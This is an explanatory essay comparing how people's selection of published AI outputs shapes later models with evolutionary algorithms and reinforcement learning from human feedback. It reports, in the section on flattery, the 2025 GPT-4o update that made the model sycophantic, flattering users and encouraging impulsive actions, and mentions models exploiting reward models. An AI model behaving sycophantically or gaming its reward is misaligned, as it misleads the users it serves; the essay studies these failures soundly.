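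If both rounds of choosing carry over fully to the next model, the two fitnesses multiply, so the developer gains no advantage from choosing first. Suppose the developer assigns a fitness of 4 to cartoons, 3 to watercolours and 1 to photographs, while the public assigns 1, 3 and 4. The products are 4, 9 and 4, so watercolours take over, although they are neither side's favourite. The developer prevails if its filter removes almost everything except its own favourites, or if the public's choices hardly affect later training.

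The paper's experiment with GPT-2 does not settle this question. It simulated a developer and a public that preferred texts of different lengths. When their preferred ranges did not overlap, the average length stabilized at around four words. The public preferred five or six words, but the paper gives the developer's range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. Four words is a compromise if the first range is correct, but it is what the developer wanted if the second is.

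### Which assumptions fit which conditions

The papers reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about who chooses and whether tastes change:

| Assumptions | Long-run result | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Several fixed, clearly different tastes, and many options per choice | Each taste keeps some of its favourites | Separate communities that each supply a steady share of the training data |
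| Tastes that follow one model, without reference data | An early leader takes over | A dominant model and a new kind of content about which few people have settled preferences |
| Tastes that follow one model, with enough reference data | A single outcome, whatever the start | Plenty of human work on the same subject |
| A developer and the public in turn, without lasting reference data | Only outputs that pass both choices remain | A strict automatic filter and a dataset made almost entirely of chosen outputs |

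Illustration may come closest to the first case, because fans of anime, wildlife photography and heavy metal album covers choose their pictures in different places. But q is a share of choices rather than people, so a community that posts little, or whose website blocks crawlers, has little influence on training however many members it has. A developer who then applies one aesthetic predictor to all the images can remove the variety that separate communities preserved.

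People are more likely to take their tastes from models when they have no earlier habits. Viewers had no preferred style of AI-made product video when these videos first appeared, so an early style could become the one they expect. Generated music presumably has much less effect on the taste of people who have listened to jazz for decades.

For a model trained on the whole web, reference data probably matter more than any of these differences, because people still make most web pages. This protection weakens if people start to write and draw like the models. Their work would still technically come from outside the loop, but it would lack the variety of older human work.

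A copying bias towards generic scenes, which all three theories leave out, could also reduce variety even where tastes are diverse and stable.

### Room for new styles

The theories concern outputs that already exist, while Gwern worries about styles that have yet to develop. A new style rarely starts out as polished as an established one. It usually develops in a small community whose members keep working on it even if outsiders see little in it, and it later spreads to a wider audience. Such a community has to be somewhat insulated from current fashions.

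Gwern fears that generative models will weaken this insulation because anyone can enter a niche and fill it with excellent work, and fashions change faster. Gwern's example is an artist who uses AI to make a long illustrated novel. The artist's 1,000 followers admire it, but by then fashion has changed and the link is 100 pages deep in the submission queue.

Suppose a new style starts with half the fitness of the established style and improves by 10% per generation. It catches up after eight generations, but in open competition its share would by then have fallen from 1% to about 0.06%. A training sample of 1,000 pictures would contain fewer than one example on average, so the style could easily disappear just before it became competitive. If a small community compared pictures in the new style only with each other, the style would survive long enough to improve.

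Gwern offers no measurements, and it is hard to know how many promising styles disappear in this way. On Artbreeder, pictures added late in a party received fewer likes and remixes, which fits the concern about attention, though a party lasts only a day. AI may also help small communities protect an unfinished style from competition with everything else on the web, if members fine-tune a model on their own pictures and choose mainly among its outputs.

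## Comparison with evolutionary algorithms

Engineers who use evolution as a search method have long known that unfinished designs need protection from polished ones. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that searches for good solutions by repeatedly selecting among many candidates and varying the ones it keeps. In 2006, NASA launched three small satellites whose antennas came out of such a program and looked like badly bent paper clips. The usual procedure has five steps:

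1. Create a population of random candidates, such as 200 sets of instructions for bending a wire.
2. Calculate the fitness of each, for example by simulating how well the antenna transmits in the required directions.
3. Select parents, giving fitter candidates a better chance.
4. Produce offspring by combining parts of two parents (crossover) and making small random changes (mutation).
5. Replace some or all of the old population with the offspring and return to step 2, until a candidate is good enough or time runs out.

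Someone who publishes one of four butterfly pictures carries out steps 2 and 3 at once, and training the next model takes the place of steps 4 and 5. The match is loose because each new antenna has one or two parents, while a model learns from millions of pictures together. Many evolutionary algorithms also copy the best candidate unchanged into the next generation, so the best fitness never falls. The publication loop has a partial equivalent, since a picture that stays online can enter the training sets of several later models.

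### Sampling, selecting and refitting

Estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which computer scientists developed in the 1990s, are a closer match because they have no individual parents. They store a probability distribution over possible solutions, draw a sample from it, keep the best candidates and fit the distribution to those. The best-known relative of this family is the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in the late 1990s. If E_t is the set of candidates kept in round t, the method picks the new parameters θ that maximise

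Σ ln p_θ(x), summed over all x in E_t

Developers train a language model by maximising the same kind of sum over its training texts. If published outputs made up the whole training set, the publication loop would therefore be a cross-entropy method in which people do the selecting. Generating four butterfly pictures is the sampling step, publishing one is the selection step, and training is the refitting step. The main difference is that the cross-entropy method ranks all candidates on one scale and keeps, say, the top tenth, while each user compares only a few pictures and applies a personal standard.

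The cross-entropy method has a well-known weakness that the loop could share. Selection narrows the distribution, so the search may stop before it reaches the best solution. In the earlier brightness example, where users always publish the brightest of four pictures, the published pictures have an average of 60.3 instead of 50, but a standard deviation of only 7.0 instead of 10. If the next model fits a new bell curve to these pictures alone, the second round gains 7.2 points and the third 5.1. The total gain is

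10.3 × (1 + 0.70 + 0.70² + …) = 10.3 / (1 − 0.70), or about 34

Brightness therefore stops at about 84, even if users would have liked 100. Stricter selection, such as keeping only the brightest tenth of all pictures, gives a bigger first step (17.5 points) but narrows the curve so quickly that the total gain is only 30.

István Szita and András Lőrincz reduced this problem in 2006 while training a Tetris player with the cross-entropy method. They added extra variance after each refit, and the player became far better. Reference data also add variety to the publication loop, but they are centred on the old average and pull the model back towards it. Users who ask for things nobody has asked for before are probably a better source of new variation.

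### People as the fitness function

In interactive evolution, people judge the candidates because qualities such as beauty, unlike an antenna's fitness, have no formula. The biologist Richard Dawkins described an early example in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). His program drew stick figures, called biomorphs, from nine numerical genes. It showed him the mutated offspring of one figure, and the one he picked became the next parent. He expected shapes like trees and was surprised when some lineages came to resemble insects.

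The computer artist Karl Sims used mathematical formulas as genes, which allowed much richer pictures. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) recount in *Picbreeder* that visitors to his 1993 exhibit *Genetic Images* selected pictures by standing in front of the displays and could continue from where earlier visitors had left off.

According to a 2001 survey by Hideyuki Takagi, a person judging pictures normally gets too tired to continue after 10 to 20 generations. With 15 pictures per generation, that is at most 300 pictures, while a program can score millions.

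Pooling many people's votes doesn't necessarily help. The Living Image Project, which ran online in 2006 and 2007, needed 300 votes for each new generation. Secretan and colleagues report that it collected 8,346 votes in 14 months and completed only 25 generations. Voters also couldn't coordinate, so one person's preference for faces could cancel another's for landscapes.

Fatigue is less of a problem for the publication loop because each user makes a few choices and stops after getting a picture worth posting. A later model can learn from millions of such choices, even if no user cares about the next generation.

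### Music by public rating

DarwinTunes, an experiment by Robert MacCallum, Armand Leroi and colleagues, divided the judging among about 7,000 people. It started with 100 random eight-second loops of sound. Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012) explains that visitors to a website heard 20 loops at a time and scored each from one ("I can't stand it!") to five ("I love it!"). The program paired the ten best loops, mixed the musical elements of each pair to create 20 new ones, and deleted the whole old batch. New Atlas adds that raters could not see one another's ratings, so a loop could not become popular just because others already liked it.

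By the time the study appeared, the music had evolved for 2,513 generations, with 20 loops rated in each, or about 50,000 loops in total. The researchers asked volunteers to rate loops from different generations without telling them which were older. The volunteers consistently preferred loops from later generations, so the improvement did not just reflect more generous ratings over time.

*How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, in Scientific American, reports that the loops' appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off. Two measurable qualities associated with appeal, the clarity of the chords and the complexity of the rhythm, followed the same pattern. The researchers estimated which combination of these qualities listeners would like most and found that the music had levelled off before reaching it, so the process had stopped producing better loops even though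 listeners could still have enjoyed them.

The most likely reason was that offspring resembled their parents too little. Crossover can separate a rhythm from the chords that suited it, and a random change is more likely to spoil a polished loop than a noisy one. Chris Adami also pointed to crossover in a commentary that the BEACON Center summarised.

The full version of Price's equation describes such a plateau. It adds a second term to the effect of selection:

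change in the average of z = (covariance of w and z) / w̄ + (average of w·Δz) / w̄

Here Δz is the average difference between a parent and its offspring. If listeners select parents that are 0.3 points more appealing than average, and the offspring are 0.3 points less appealing than those parents, the average appeal of the music stays the same despite the selection.

The publication loop should suffer less from this, because a model that learns from published pictures doesn't cut two of them in half and join the pieces. But any loss of quality in training has the same effect, and improvement stops when that loss equals the gain from choosing. Better training can therefore raise the plateau without any change in users' taste.

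DarwinTunes also left out musicians. In a reply to the study, Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012) called for more research on the relative strength of selection and transformation, meaning the changes people make to what they copy. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* similarly concludes that a theory of musical change has to consider the people who make music as well as their audience. A composer who finds a tune dull changes it on purpose, and users of image generators do something similar when they rewrite a prompt or retouch a picture. These deliberate changes make the publication loop more like ordinary culture than DarwinTunes was.

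The experiment also confirmed that human judgement takes a lot of time. MacCallum told Science Illustrated that making "a four-bar Steve Reichian jingle" took ten and a half days of human time (Steve Reich composes highly repetitive music).

### Breeding pictures from other people's pictures

Picbreeder, a website that researchers at the University of Central Florida opened in 2007, let users continue one another's work. Each picture came from a small neural network that took the position of a point and returned its colour. A user saw 15 pictures and selected one or more as parents, and the program showed 15 new ones from slightly altered networks. The networks started tiny and grew because some alterations added a node or a connection. Users could publish pictures they liked, and anyone could then evolve new pictures from them while the originals stayed available.

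By August 2010, users had published over 7,500 pictures, including faces, fish, cars and planes. The average session lasted about 20 generations, close to Takagi's limit, but the average published picture took 151 generations, spread over nearly ten successive sessions. Of the 763 pictures in the site's top-rated category, only 2% had taken 20 generations or fewer. Branching let people reach results that a single user would probably have been too tired to reach.

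Popular pictures had an average of 0.37 top-rated offspring, compared with 0.09 for all pictures. Yet most top-rated pictures came from parents that were not top-rated, and Secretan and colleagues concluded that the site should keep every picture. A developer who trains only on highly rated outputs does the opposite. This may make the next model's pictures more attractive, but it removes many of the pictures from which later favourites could have developed.

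Ten users, about 2% of those registered, published more than half of the top-rated pictures, and most visitors evolved nothing. Selection can therefore reflect a small group's taste instead of the public's, as with the ratings behind LAION's aesthetic predictor.

### When a discovery becomes a target

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether Picbreeder's own algorithm could find its pictures again. They chose six pictures as targets and replaced the human users with a program that scored candidates by their similarity to the target. They did 20 runs per target, each with a population of 150 and up to 30,000 generations.

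| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Connections in the original network | Connections in the new networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 | 26 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp (an abstract pattern) | 5 | 0 | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 57 | – |

The skull's ancestors, which looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, explain the failures. Users chose these pictures because they liked them, without a skull in mind. A program that rewards similarity to a skull would discard the doughnut. It selects pictures that match a few more points of the target and so assembles the image bit by bit, which also explains why the successful networks were so much larger than the originals.

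A poor similarity score does not seem to explain the failures. When Woolley and Stanley gave the program the right network structure for the simplest target and let it adjust only the connection strengths, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They also argue that a more accurate score would penalise the doughnut even more.

A better objection is that the comparison is uneven. Picbreeder's users only had to find pictures they liked, and the skull was one of thousands that qualified, while the algorithm had to reproduce that particular picture. Woolley and Stanley partly accept this, since they suggest judging such a system by whether it keeps producing interesting pictures. Even so, all of Picbreeder's users together had seen only about two million pictures by early 2011 (140,000 generations of 15), while a single failed run of the algorithm scored 4.5 million.

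The result applies to this kind of search, not to every method. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues reproduced the skull almost perfectly with gradient descent. They first rearranged the Picbreeder network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a second network the same layout and random starting values, and trained it to return the right colour at every point.

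The two networks draw the same skull in different ways. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right halves share most of their calculations, and separate parts control features such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing one connection can open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only in the last layer, and changing a connection usually distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call this second arrangement a fractured entangled representation. They suspect that large models also have it, and that it makes generalising and creating new things harder for them.

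The evidence about large models is much weaker. One of their examples is GPT-3, from 2020, which correctly added pencils, pens and erasers but miscounted chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such mistakes are rarer in newer models and that the skulls are a toy example. They also don't blame gradient descent itself, because the main cause could be training towards a single fixed target.

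A Picbreeder user who branches from a skull gets a copy of its network, including the shared calculations for the two halves. In the publication loop, a later model that trains on a published skull gets only the picture. People may choose outputs as freely and playfully as they did on Picbreeder, but gradient descent then imitates those outputs, much as it did in the trained copy, so the later model may not inherit a good way of making them.

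### Protecting diversity on purpose

Programmers have several ways to stop one kind of candidate from taking over. A simple one is fitness sharing, in which the program divides each candidate's fitness by the number of similar candidates. In the butterfly model, where photographs, watercolours and cartoons have a fitness of 1, 2 and 4, this means dividing by each kind's share:

p_{t+1}(x) ∝ p_t(x) · w(x) / p_t(x) = w(x)

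The shares reach 14%, 29% and 57% after one generation and stay there, while ordinary selection would leave only cartoons. Something similar happens online when people tire of a style they see too often. Removing near-duplicates from training data also has this effect, and Adobe Stock's rejection of pictures that resemble others in its library may too.

Another method divides the population into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange a few candidates. Fan forums and art communities resemble islands as long as their members mostly compare pictures among themselves. The resemblance ends when a crawler collects all their pictures and a developer trains one model on them.

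Novelty search goes further and ignores quality altogether. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who developed it, argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that the more ambitious a goal is, the less useful it is as a guide to the next step. Their program scores a candidate by its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, among both the current population and an archive of earlier candidates:

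novelty(x) = (1/k) · Σ distance(x, neighbour i)

In a maze with a dead end right next to the exit, a robot rewarded for being close to the exit will stay in the dead end. Once a few robots have been there, novelty search stops rewarding it and favours robots that go elsewhere. In such mazes, novelty search found solutions more often and faster than a search that rewarded closeness to the exit, and with simpler networks.

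Quality-diversity algorithms combine both aims. The best known, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates into cells by features the programmer picks. For pictures of butterflies, these could be the number of colours and the size of the wings. Each cell keeps the best candidate found so far, and a new candidate competes only with the one in its own cell. A dull picture with an unusual combination of features therefore survives until a better one with the same combination appears, and its offspring may do well in other cells.

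Online communities may provide some of this by accident. A watercolour contest works like a cell, because its entries don't have to beat photographs. Hashtags and categories also separate pictures into groups, though less strictly. The web also serves as an archive, since unpopular pictures often stay online for years. Picbreeder did this deliberately by keeping every published picture and showing eight random ones on its front page. But a popularity ranking or a single quality filter compares pictures from different groups, which an algorithm with cells never does.

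### Replacing the choosers with a model

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the variety of choosers matters. It replaced the users of a rebuilt Picbreeder with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can interpret pictures. The model branched from published pictures, selected parents for 20 generations and published one result. Each run had 2,000 such sessions, and each version of the experiment had six runs.

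With a single unmodified chooser, the archive filled with near-copies of the same few shapes, such as foxes. Earle and colleagues measured how widely the pictures spread in a space where similar pictures lie close together. The single chooser scored 0.614, about the same as random choices (0.612), while Picbreeder's human users scored 0.681.

They then gave the model different personalities through short instructions. Ten personalities didn't help (0.605), because each stuck to its own kind of picture. One, looking for the colour of terracotta clay, published a long series of nearly identical reddish squares. A hundred personalities raised the score to 0.659 and a thousand to 0.665. Earle and colleagues suspect, but have not confirmed, that with so many personalities a chooser rarely sees its own earlier pictures and has to start from another's.

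Some of the additional variety was worthless. With many personalities, 10% to 20% of the archive consisted of flickering grey patterns that no person could interpret. Making random choices in a tenth to a quarter of cases is an easier way to add variety (Earle and colleagues tried 5%, 25% and more), but the pictures became less sharp as the share of random choices grew. More memory could make the results worse. When the model's memory covered its last ten steps, several runs produced many nearly photographic soda can lids. On the project's web page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the top-rated list of one such run consists entirely of these lids, each with a perfect score from the model.

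This suggests a risk for a publication loop in which programs choose what to post. It also gives some support to the idea, found in the theory of Falahati and colleagues, that many people with different tastes preserve variety, although giving one model a thousand instructions is not equivalent to having a thousand people choose.

The same web page compares three skull networks. When the researchers changed single connections in the network bred by the AI model, its picture usually still looked like a skull, unlike the picture from the conventionally trained copy. But the changes corresponded to clear features, such as a wink, only in the human-bred network. Gradual growth without a fixed target may therefore explain part of what Kumar and colleagues found, and human choice another part, though three networks are too few to be sure.

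### When a program keeps the score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies evolution to computer programs. The user provides a first version of a program and a second program that scores it. AlphaEvolve takes earlier versions from its archive, shows them to Gemini language models along with their scores, and asks for improvements. It runs each new version, scores it and adds the promising ones to the archive. The language models replace random mutation, which means many of the changes make sense even before selection.

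One of its early results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. A program can detect this difference by counting. Human ratings are far less precise. If people's ratings of the same picture have a standard deviation of one point on a five-point scale, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 points between two pictures requires about 6,300 ratings of each (at the usual 5% significance level). Thousands of small improvements can therefore add up when the scoring is automatic, but people choosing what to publish will miss most of them.

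A fixed score also means the same thing in every generation, unlike the judgment of an audience, which gets bored or changes its mind. AlphaEvolve can therefore compare a new program with one from thousands of attempts earlier and keep the better one.

A precise score isn't necessarily a useful one, as Woolley and Stanley's runs of 4.5 million pictures each showed. AlphaEvolve's archive therefore combines features of MAP-Elites and islands, so that a program with a mediocre score can still become the ancestor of a good one. ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released later in 2025, also rejects new programs that are too similar to existing ones before testing them. Neither method helps with qualities that the score leaves out. If the score counts only multiplications, the search may accept a program that uses far too much memory, a problem that a programmer might have noticed before publishing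 it.

AlphaEvolve's language models stay the same during a search and only the archive improves, whereas the publication loop changes the model itself. TTT-Discover, a system from early 2026, combines the two by using reinforcement learning to train a language model on the scores of its own attempts while it works on a single problem.

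## Comparison with reinforcement learning

TTT-Discover is unusual because it trains on a single problem, but most leading language models now learn partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Lambert (2026) estimates in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that developers now use more computing power for this than for pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text. Developers who train models this way are deliberately running something like the publication loop.

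### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became widely known through InstructGPT, a model OpenAI presented in 2022. InstructGPT was trained in three steps, which Lambert calls canonical. First, people write good answers, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them. People then compare the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

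The reward model usually assumes the Bradley–Terry rule, which also describes choices between two outputs in the publication loop. If people prefer a cartoon butterfly to a photograph in 80% of comparisons, the two rewards differ by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, which corresponds to a fitness ratio of 4 to 1. RLHF therefore has to estimate the r(x) that the theory of the publication loop takes as given.

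The estimate is reliable only for outputs similar to those people compared. A language model that did nothing but maximise it could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, p_0, and maximise

(average of r under p) − β · KL(p‖p_0)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

p(x) = p_0(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z

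where Z makes the shares add up to 1. To check this, call the solution q. The quantity to maximise can be rewritten as β ln Z − β · KL(p‖q). The first term is the same for every p, and the second is zero when p equals q and negative otherwise.

In the butterfly example, the first model draws 70% photographs, 20% watercolours and 10% cartoons. With β = 1/3, it scores 0.28 if it doesn't change. Drawing only cartoons gives the highest reward, but the penalty reduces the score to 0.62. The best compromise is 8% photographs, 18% watercolours and 74% cartoons, with a score of 0.72.

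### Why t rounds of choosing match β = 1/t

These are also the butterfly shares after three generations of choosing. Ferbach and colleagues noticed that the formulas agree in general. After t rounds of ideal curation, the share of x is proportional to p_0(x) · e^(t·r(x)), which is the RLHF solution with β = 1/t. A typical setting of β = 0.1 corresponds to ten generations. If each generation of the publication loop takes a year, one such training run can change a model as much as ten years of ideal curation.

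In reinforcement learning, β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If a developer keeps β at 0.1, the end point of training is fixed, and more training won't move the model past it. In the publication loop, the equivalent β falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on, so the equivalent penalty weakens with every generation.

The equivalence requires a very large number of options per choice. With two or four pictures, no single β gives exactly the same shares. The equivalence also assumes that people's preferences stay fixed and that each model reproduces the chosen outputs perfectly. RLHF reaches its formula only if training finds the optimum, and even then the formula holds only for the estimated reward.

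Finally, the equivalence assumes that each model trains only on chosen outputs. Ferbach and colleagues compare reference data to the KL penalty, since both let the reward rise while limiting how far the model moves. But the penalty strongly discourages new kinds of output and barely discourages losing rare ones. Suppose the earlier pet model stops saying "tortoise", which had a probability of 5%. This increases KL(p‖p_0) by only −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. If the model instead says "dragon" 5% of the time, a word the starting model gave a one-in-a-million probability, the divergence is about 0.49. Reference data would bring "tortoise" back at every generation.

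### Training on the winners

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the closest deliberate counterpart of the publication loop. A developer draws several answers to each prompt, keeps the ones that a reward model or verifier rates best and fine-tunes the model on those. Lambert lists it among the standard methods of post-training, the stage after pre-training. Developers often repeat the cycle of generating, scoring and training during this stage. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the method between two stages of reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1. If a program picked one butterfly out of four and the model then trained on the picks, that would be one generation of the loop, except that the picks would not pass through the web.

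Expert iteration repeats this kind of step so that each improvement helps find the next. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber introduced it in 2017 for the board game Hex. A search that looked several moves ahead found better moves than their neural network did alone. The network learned to imitate those moves, and the improved network made the search stronger. With language models, sampling many answers and keeping the correct ones can replace the search.

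Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of its attempts. With 64 attempts at a problem, it has a 96% chance of finding at least one correct solution. If training on these correct solutions raises the success rate to 30%, eight attempts give it a 94% chance. The developer can then move on to harder problems.

If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 5% of the time, a developer who kept every correct solution would collect 18 times as many for the first problem as for the second. Keeping the same number of solutions for each problem avoids this imbalance. Nobody makes this correction when people publish outputs, so the things models already do well may take up more and more of the published material.

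### Policy gradients and replicators

Policy-gradient methods, which include the algorithm behind InstructGPT, also learn from the losers. After drawing an output x, they change the model's parameters by

η · (r(x) − average reward) · ∇ ln p(x)

where η is the step size and ∇ ln p(x) is the direction that raises the probability of x fastest. An above-average output becomes more probable and a below-average one less probable. DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm takes the average over a group of answers to the same prompt. It resembles a user with four butterflies who tells the model how good each of them was instead of just publishing the best.

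Reinforcement learning compares an output's reward with the average reward, just as the continuous replicator equation compares a type's fitness with the average fitness. For a simple model with one parameter per output, the two processes are identical if the developer uses the natural gradient, a version of the gradient that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities. With an ordinary gradient, an output's parameter changes in proportion to how often the model produces that output, because the model learns from an output only when it produces it.

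This gives common outputs an advantage. Suppose a model draws 70% photographs, 29% watercolours and 1% cartoons, with the usual rewards. Under the replicator equation, cartoons gain on watercolours from the start because people prefer them. With an ordinary policy gradient, the watercolour parameter initially rises about 12 times as fast as the cartoon parameter, so watercolours pull ahead. Such "rich-get-richer dynamics" are one of three main ideas in Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which examines how much the starting model influences the result.

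In a real network, outputs share parameters, so training on one also changes the probability of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) uses this to define strategies. Two solutions to a math problem belong to the same strategy if training on either makes the other more probable and both respond similarly to training on other solutions. In a test with a Qwen model, these groups largely matched solution methods that people would recognise. A strategy is a good candidate for a unit of selection because its members become more or less probable together.

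### What publishing leaves out

The rejected outputs are usually lost in the publication loop. Suppose 27% of the published butterflies are cartoons. If only 10% of the butterflies the model draws are cartoons, people clearly prefer cartoons, but if 27% are, people have no preference. Someone who collects the published pictures from the web cannot tell these cases apart, so they cannot estimate the reward, check whether it is sensible or train a model to maximize it. The company that runs the image generator could do all three from its records.

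Rejected outputs matter most once a model is already good. If 95% of its pictures have correct hands, another such picture teaches it very little, while the other 5% show which mistakes it still makes.

Prompts often get lost too. A user may post the butterfly in the bathroom with the caption "Monday morning", and a later model learns to connect the picture with Mondays. The user's choice still makes such pictures more common, but it does little to help the model follow instructions. JourneyDB is better in this respect because it includes the prompts.

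The publication loop has no designed penalty to keep it near its starting point. Reference data often keep it there, but only as long as people keep producing them and developers keep using them. Still, a published text at least had to make sense to the person who posted it. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied the seemingly nonsensical language that models can develop in their written reasoning when a verifier scores only the result. He proved that this kind of training allows unlimited drift, while supervised fine-tuning, which imitates given texts, does not. He also proved that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. The publication loop imitates texts, so it is probably less prone to such drift.

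The publication loop is also far slower. Lambert reports that Reflection AI's model Beam made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks of reinforcement learning, or about 41 per second. At that rate, matching the number of pictures in JourneyDB would take less than a day and a half. A generation of the publication loop normally takes months or years. The slower pace gives people time to notice a bad trend, but it also delays the effect of any correction.

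People who choose which AI outputs to publish don't mean to train anything. A developer can tell paid raters to check facts or ignore length, and can replace raters who don't. Nobody can give such instructions to millions of people posting pictures. But those people may sometimes choose more carefully than raters, because their names are on what they post.

### When users rewarded flattery

Deliberate training can go wrong even with many safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

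OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company combines several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update that made its model more sycophantic added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, such as those to the model's memory of users, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

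A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal but 2 points higher with users. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher. For β = 0.1, the first set of weights divides the ratio of flattering to honest answers by about 55, and the second multiplies it by about 7.

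OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. Those reactions were a weak check because the update had been trained partly for users' approval. OpenAI wrote in an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In El and Zou's simulations, audience approval similarly made misleading texts more common.

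OpenAI reversed the update quickly. It finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It could do this because it controlled the model and still had the old version. Nobody can restore an earlier version of the web, although a developer can leave pages from a certain period out of the training data.

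The publication loop may be less prone to this failure. People can enjoy being flattered in private without wanting to post the conversation, and those who do post it may be making fun of it. Publication depends more on what people want others to see, which has its own distortions, such as people sharing a picture because it angers them.

### Lost variety

Training on human preferences can also make outputs more alike. In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on models that are now old. The models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar inputs better, but their answers to the same prompt varied much less.

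Later studies have tried to identify which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports Liu's finding that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety while DPO, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, reduced it. After DPO, the answers to 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test all had the same meaning. This is partly desirable, because many of these questions have one correct answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that other models lose the most variety during supervised fine-tuning, and that some models are more varied than the data they are supposed to match.

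A model can repeat a cliché simply because it imitates its training data. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced one cliché of AI fiction, a lighthouse and a character called Elias, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. That model could have learned the cliché from those stories without anyone preferring it.

A preference for the familiar could explain part of the loss. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes work by Zhang and colleagues from 2025, who found that raters tend to favour answers that an untuned model considers probable, even when the alternatives are equally correct. They call this typicality bias. If it adds α · ln p_0(x) to the reward, the RLHF solution becomes

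p(x) ∝ p_0(x)^(1 + α/β) · e^(quality(x)/β)

Suppose all butterflies are equally good, and take α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. The exponent is then 3. Photographs rise from 70% to 97% of the output, and diversity (D) falls from 0.46 to 0.05. Ten rounds of ideal curation with the same bias would have the same effect. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because even a perfect estimate of people's preferences would include the bias.

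Much of the variety may still be available in the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, in which a user asks for, for example, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities and then draws one at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls, even though they can describe the even distribution correctly. But few users ask for probabilities, and the publication loop depends on what people usually get and post.

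### Do different models give the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 70 language models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered 100 open-ended questions 50 times, and the researchers scored how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. Random pairs from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same question was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

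Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to different questions are a poor baseline, because answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs like this scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so shared topic and vocabulary don't explain all of the similarity. But nobody has measured how similar people's answers to these questions would be to each other.

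Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river. Time produced some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt made answers more varied. Neither study separates the effect of preference training from that of similar training data, which may also make models resemble each other.

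Even the weaker version of the finding matters for the publication loop. Snoswell expects using many different systems to protect against collapse, but this protection is limited if the systems produce very similar outputs.

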